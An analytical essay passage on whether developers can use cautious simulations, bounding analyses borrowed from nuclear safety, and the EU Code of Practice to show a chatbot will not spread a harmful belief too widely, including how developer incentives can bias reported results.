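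The cautious simulator's strength depends on its 99% sensitivity, and a small drop matters. *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, a trial of how doctors read test results, includes a quiz about a test with 90% sensitivity and 50% specificity. That test has a positive likelihood ratio of 1.8 and a negative one of 0.2. If a simulator had the same figures, an unflagged chatbot would have a 2.2% chance of being dangerous, about ten times the 0.2% for the cautious simulator.

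A developer could not easily establish the difference from a track record. To be 95% confident that a simulator misses at most 1% of dangerous cases, the developer would have to test it on about 300 such cases without a miss. Nobody has a record of 300 cases in which a chatbot spread a harmful belief to more than 600,000 people. Past rumours could stand in for some of them if the developer could show that beliefs from a chatbot spread in a similar way.

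The third premise also limits how sensitive any simulator can be. Suppose that 20 of the 100 dangerous chatbots would cause harm through a path that the cautious simulator leaves out, and that it flags only half of these 20, the same rate as for safe chatbots. It then misses about 11 dangerous chatbots instead of one, and the chance that an unflagged chatbot is dangerous rises to 2.3%. Cautious inputs do little to prevent these misses, although they make up for errors in the paths the developer has modelled.

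### How nuclear engineers rule accidents out

Nuclear engineers can't establish sensitivity from a track record either, because serious accidents are too rare. Instead, they make a model so pessimistic that it should not miss a danger. Drouin and colleagues describe how a plant operator can use this approach, called screening, to leave an item out of a detailed risk assessment. Sometimes no calculation is necessary, as with the risk of an avalanche in the middle of a desert. Otherwise the operator can choose among three kinds of analysis, from the most pessimistic to the least:

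- A bounding analysis assumes the worst credible outcome and an upper limit on how likely it is.
- A conservative analysis gives a higher risk than the best estimate, though not necessarily the highest credible risk.
- A realistic but limited analysis works through the item step by step, in only as much detail as the decision needs.

The operator can bound the risk of fire in a room, for example, by assuming that every fire destroys all the equipment and that the sprinklers never work. It can bound the risk of human error by assuming that staff always make the mistake. If the risk is still negligible under these assumptions, the operator can ignore it. If it isn't, the operator tries a less pessimistic analysis or builds a full model.

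Failing a bounding analysis therefore does not rule a risk in. If a plant is unsafe only on the assumption that staff always make the mistake, the operator needs a better analysis. This kind of model can show that a risk is negligible but is poor evidence that a risk is serious, which is the opposite of the asymmetry in the argument.

Pessimistic assumptions can also remove the need to analyse every path. In a reactor safety report, EDF Energy first selects the most demanding events for each safety function from the possible events, then analyses those using conservative assumptions. If the reactor copes with the most demanding events, it should cope with milder ones. The engineers still have to identify the most demanding events correctly, and Drouin and colleagues define the worst credible outcome only in relation to known outcomes. Neither method protects against an accident that no one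 has thought of.

Another limit of the nuclear precedent is that it doesn't show pessimistic models work for problems like persuasion. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by representatives of Britain's nuclear operators, requires conservatism when engineers analyse the accidents a plant must be designed to withstand. But it recommends best estimates for severe accidents, which are the closer parallel to a spreading belief.

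### Can a developer bound the spread of a belief?

A developer could try a bounding analysis without simulation. If the chatbot directly persuades at most 100,000 adults and R is at most 0.8, the total is at most 500,000, which is within the limit. Both figures have to be genuine upper bounds.

The developer can enforce a limit on direct persuasion by restricting access. If only 100,000 adults can use the chatbot, it can directly persuade at most 100,000 people. A limit on R is much harder to justify. Assuming that everybody who hears the belief adopts it would be equivalent to assuming that staff always make the mistake. If each believer tells seven people, R is then 7 and the belief reaches most of the country. No developer could release a chatbot on that basis, and the result would not help determine whether the chatbot was dangerous.

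The figure of 0.8 is therefore a conservative estimate rather than a bound, and the whole claim depends on it. A developer might get 0.8 by adding a 60% margin to the Austrian study of licence fees, which corresponds to R = 0.5, but that study doesn't show that 60% is enough for a belief that comes from a chatbot. A simulation can't provide the bound either, because the developer would first have to show that simulated people pass beliefs on at least as readily as real people do.

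The European Commission's Code of Practice appears to allow a simple bounding analysis. According to the Code, developers will often need state-of-the-art methods unless they can conclusively rule out a risk with a less advanced method. An enforced limit on access combined with a well-supported limit on R might meet that condition, but probably not if the limit on R depends on expert judgement.

Some kinds of harm are easier to bound because they have a deadline. Suppose the false belief is about where to vote, so that it does no further damage after election day, and there is time for only three rounds of onward persuasion. The total is then

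100,000 × (1 + R + R² + R³)

With R = 1.2, the total is about 537,000, so the claim holds even though the belief would eventually have spread through much of the country. The total stays within the limit for R up to about 1.27, compared with 0.83 without a deadline. The developer would still have to justify the number of rounds. If people repeat the belief within hours instead of weeks, far more than three rounds could happen before the election.

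A developer can also compare the model with another one instead of bounding R. The Code allows a signatory to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, raises no materially different risk scenarios and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. If a new chatbot is no more persuasive than an old one and has the same users, R should be about the same for both, whatever its value.

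This comparison would support a claim that the new chatbot adds little risk. To support a claim of fewer than 600,000 believers, somebody would also need to have measured how widely beliefs spread from the old one. The developer may never have done so, since a model can qualify as a reference partly because it was on the market before the Code was published. The comparison would also fail if the new chatbot attracted many more users, even with identical benchmark scores.

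### When pessimistic assumptions lower the estimate

A bounding analysis works only if more pessimistic inputs produce a more pessimistic result. This holds in the simple formula, where raising R always raises the total, but it may not hold in a more realistic model, because people react to what is happening around them.

Suppose each round lasts a month, and newspapers start correcting the falsehood if more than 90,000 people pick it up from others in a single month. The corrections reduce R to 0.3 from the following month. With 100,000 adults directly persuaded, the results are:

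| R before any corrections | People persuaded by others in the first month | Do newspapers respond? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80,000 | No | 500,000 |
| 0.89 | 89,000 | No | about 909,000 |
| 0.95 | 95,000 | Yes | about 236,000 |

The claim would be false if R were 0.89, but a developer whose best estimate was 0.8 might miss this. It might test only 0.95 as a pessimistic value, get a total of 236,000 and conclude that it had a wide margin. The most dangerous belief in this example spreads just slowly enough to escape attention, so the developer has to test the whole range, not only its upper end.

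Pessimistic assumptions can also fail because the spread estimate is the difference between a run with the chatbot and a run without it. Suppose that in a realistic simulation, 1 million people hold the belief without the chatbot and 1.7 million hold it with the chatbot, a difference of 700,000. To be cautious, the developer then makes everyone easier to persuade. Websites and friends now convince more people in both runs, and the totals might become 4 million and 4.5 million. The difference falls to 500,000, which is within the limit.

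Nuclear engineers have similar problems on a smaller scale. The Safety Case Forum describes a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid. Its designers installed four cooling coils for the hottest liquid they expected. In operation the liquid became too cold, so the operators shut down two coils. If either had developed a leak, restarting it could have carried radioactive liquid outside the shielding. The cautious assumption about heat had created this danger, which a later safety review identified before anything happened.

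A different problem is that pessimistic assumptions multiply, so a developer that was moderately cautious about every input could never rule the risk out. In the guide's example, three inputs to a calculation of radiation dose are each ten times worse than the best estimate, so the result is 1,000 times worse. Estimates of spread are even more sensitive. Suppose R = 0.7 is the product of how often believers raise the subject, how many people they tell each time and the share who agree. Increasing each input by 30% raises R to about 1.54, and the belief no longer dies out by itself.

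The guide reports that using average values for nearly all inputs and bounding values for only one or two can limit this effect. For some calculations, this gives a result close to the level that the true value has only a 5% chance of exceeding. A developer could use average values for reach and direct persuasion, and a very cautious value for onward transmission. This would apply the most caution to the most uncertain input, but the developer would still need evidence for the cautious value.

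### False alarms and false reassurance

Whether the selective or the cautious simulator is better depends on how bad it is to release a dangerous chatbot compared with withholding a safe one. Suppose withholding one safe chatbot counts as a loss of 1. The table shows the total loss from four policies applied to the same 1,000 chatbots, under two assumptions about the loss from releasing a dangerous one.

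| Policy | Dangerous release costs 5 | Dangerous release costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Release every chatbot | 500 | 5,000 |
| Withhold every chatbot | 900 | 900 |
| Release those the selective simulator doesn't flag | 290 | 2,090 |
| Release those the cautious simulator doesn't flag | 455 | 500 |

If a dangerous release is five times as bad as a false alarm, the selective simulator is the best guide. If it is 50 times as bad, following the selective simulator is worse than withholding every chatbot, because the simulator misses 40 dangerous ones. At that ratio, a developer should release a chatbot only if the chance that it is dangerous is below about 2%. A chatbot that the selective simulator doesn't flag still has a 4.7% chance of being dangerous, so the simulator's result could never justify a release. For severe harms, a simulation that seems reasonably accurate may therefore be useless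 for ruling the risk out.

The cautious simulator does better in that case, but 450 of its 549 flags are false alarms. The Safety Case Forum warns that excessive caution in nuclear safety can not only cost money but also delay the removal of a hazard and expose maintenance workers to radiation during unnecessary inspections. At one site, engineers overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and fitted a door that was meant to lock when fuel was present. In testing, the door still opened because the radiation was too weak to trigger the lock. According to the Forum's guide, such events can discredit the whole process. An AI company's staff might likewise learn to ignore a simulator that flags half of all safe chatbots.

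False alarms do less harm if the developer treats a flag as a reason to investigate. When the cautious simulator flags a chatbot, the developer can study onward transmission among real people before deciding, much as a nuclear operator tries a more detailed analysis after an item fails the first one. Most of the 450 safe chatbots would then be delayed instead of banned.

False reassurance is harder to correct because the developer has no reason to look further. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* lists excessive trust in evaluations among the limitations of model evaluation. A developer that trusted a low estimate of how far a belief would spread might also spend less on monitoring, and would then take longer to notice if the belief did spread.

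### The developer's interest in the result

These figures are for a developer that runs the simulator once and reports the result. But developers want to release their products, and they can choose the simulation's network, prompts and settings. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues includes the defeater that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks on which the model does badly. The equivalent for persuasion would be to choose simulated people who rarely repeat what they hear.

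Suppose a developer tries five versions of the selective simulator, whose errors are independent, and reports only those that raise no flag. A dangerous chatbot has a 92% chance of passing at least one of the five, and a safe one is almost certain to. A reader who sees only the favourable report should lower their estimate of the risk from 10% to 9.3%, instead of 4.7%. The cautious simulator is more reliable under this kind of reporting, because a dangerous chatbot has only about a 5% chance of passing at least one of five versions, but the remaining risk still rises from 0.2% to about 0.6%.

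Critics of the developer may have the opposite incentive. If a campaign group runs five versions of the selective simulator and publishes any flag, a reader should raise their estimate of the risk to only about 21%, instead of 40%. An alarm from someone who wanted one is weak evidence, as is reassurance from someone who wanted to release the chatbot. An alarm is more convincing when the developer reports it, because the developer had good reason to look for a more favourable version.

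The way people check results can also introduce bias. The Safety Case Forum advises analysts whose calculated dose is slightly above a threshold to look intensively for unnecessary pessimism to remove. This is reasonable when the pessimism is excessive, but analysts who look for errors only when a result is unwelcome will correct the errors that make a system look dangerous and leave the ones that make it look safe. A developer that re-examines its friendship network when the total is 625,000 should examine it just as carefully when the total is 575,000.

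Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders validate the choice of test tasks, and a developer could also have them validate the simulator's inputs. The European Code defines an independent external party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and whose conclusions the developer does not control. Such a party could choose the versions of the simulator before anyone runs them and publish every result. It could also decide in advance which observations would lead to the chatbot's withdrawal, since, as Goemans and colleagues warn, developers have strong incentives to keep a released model on the market.
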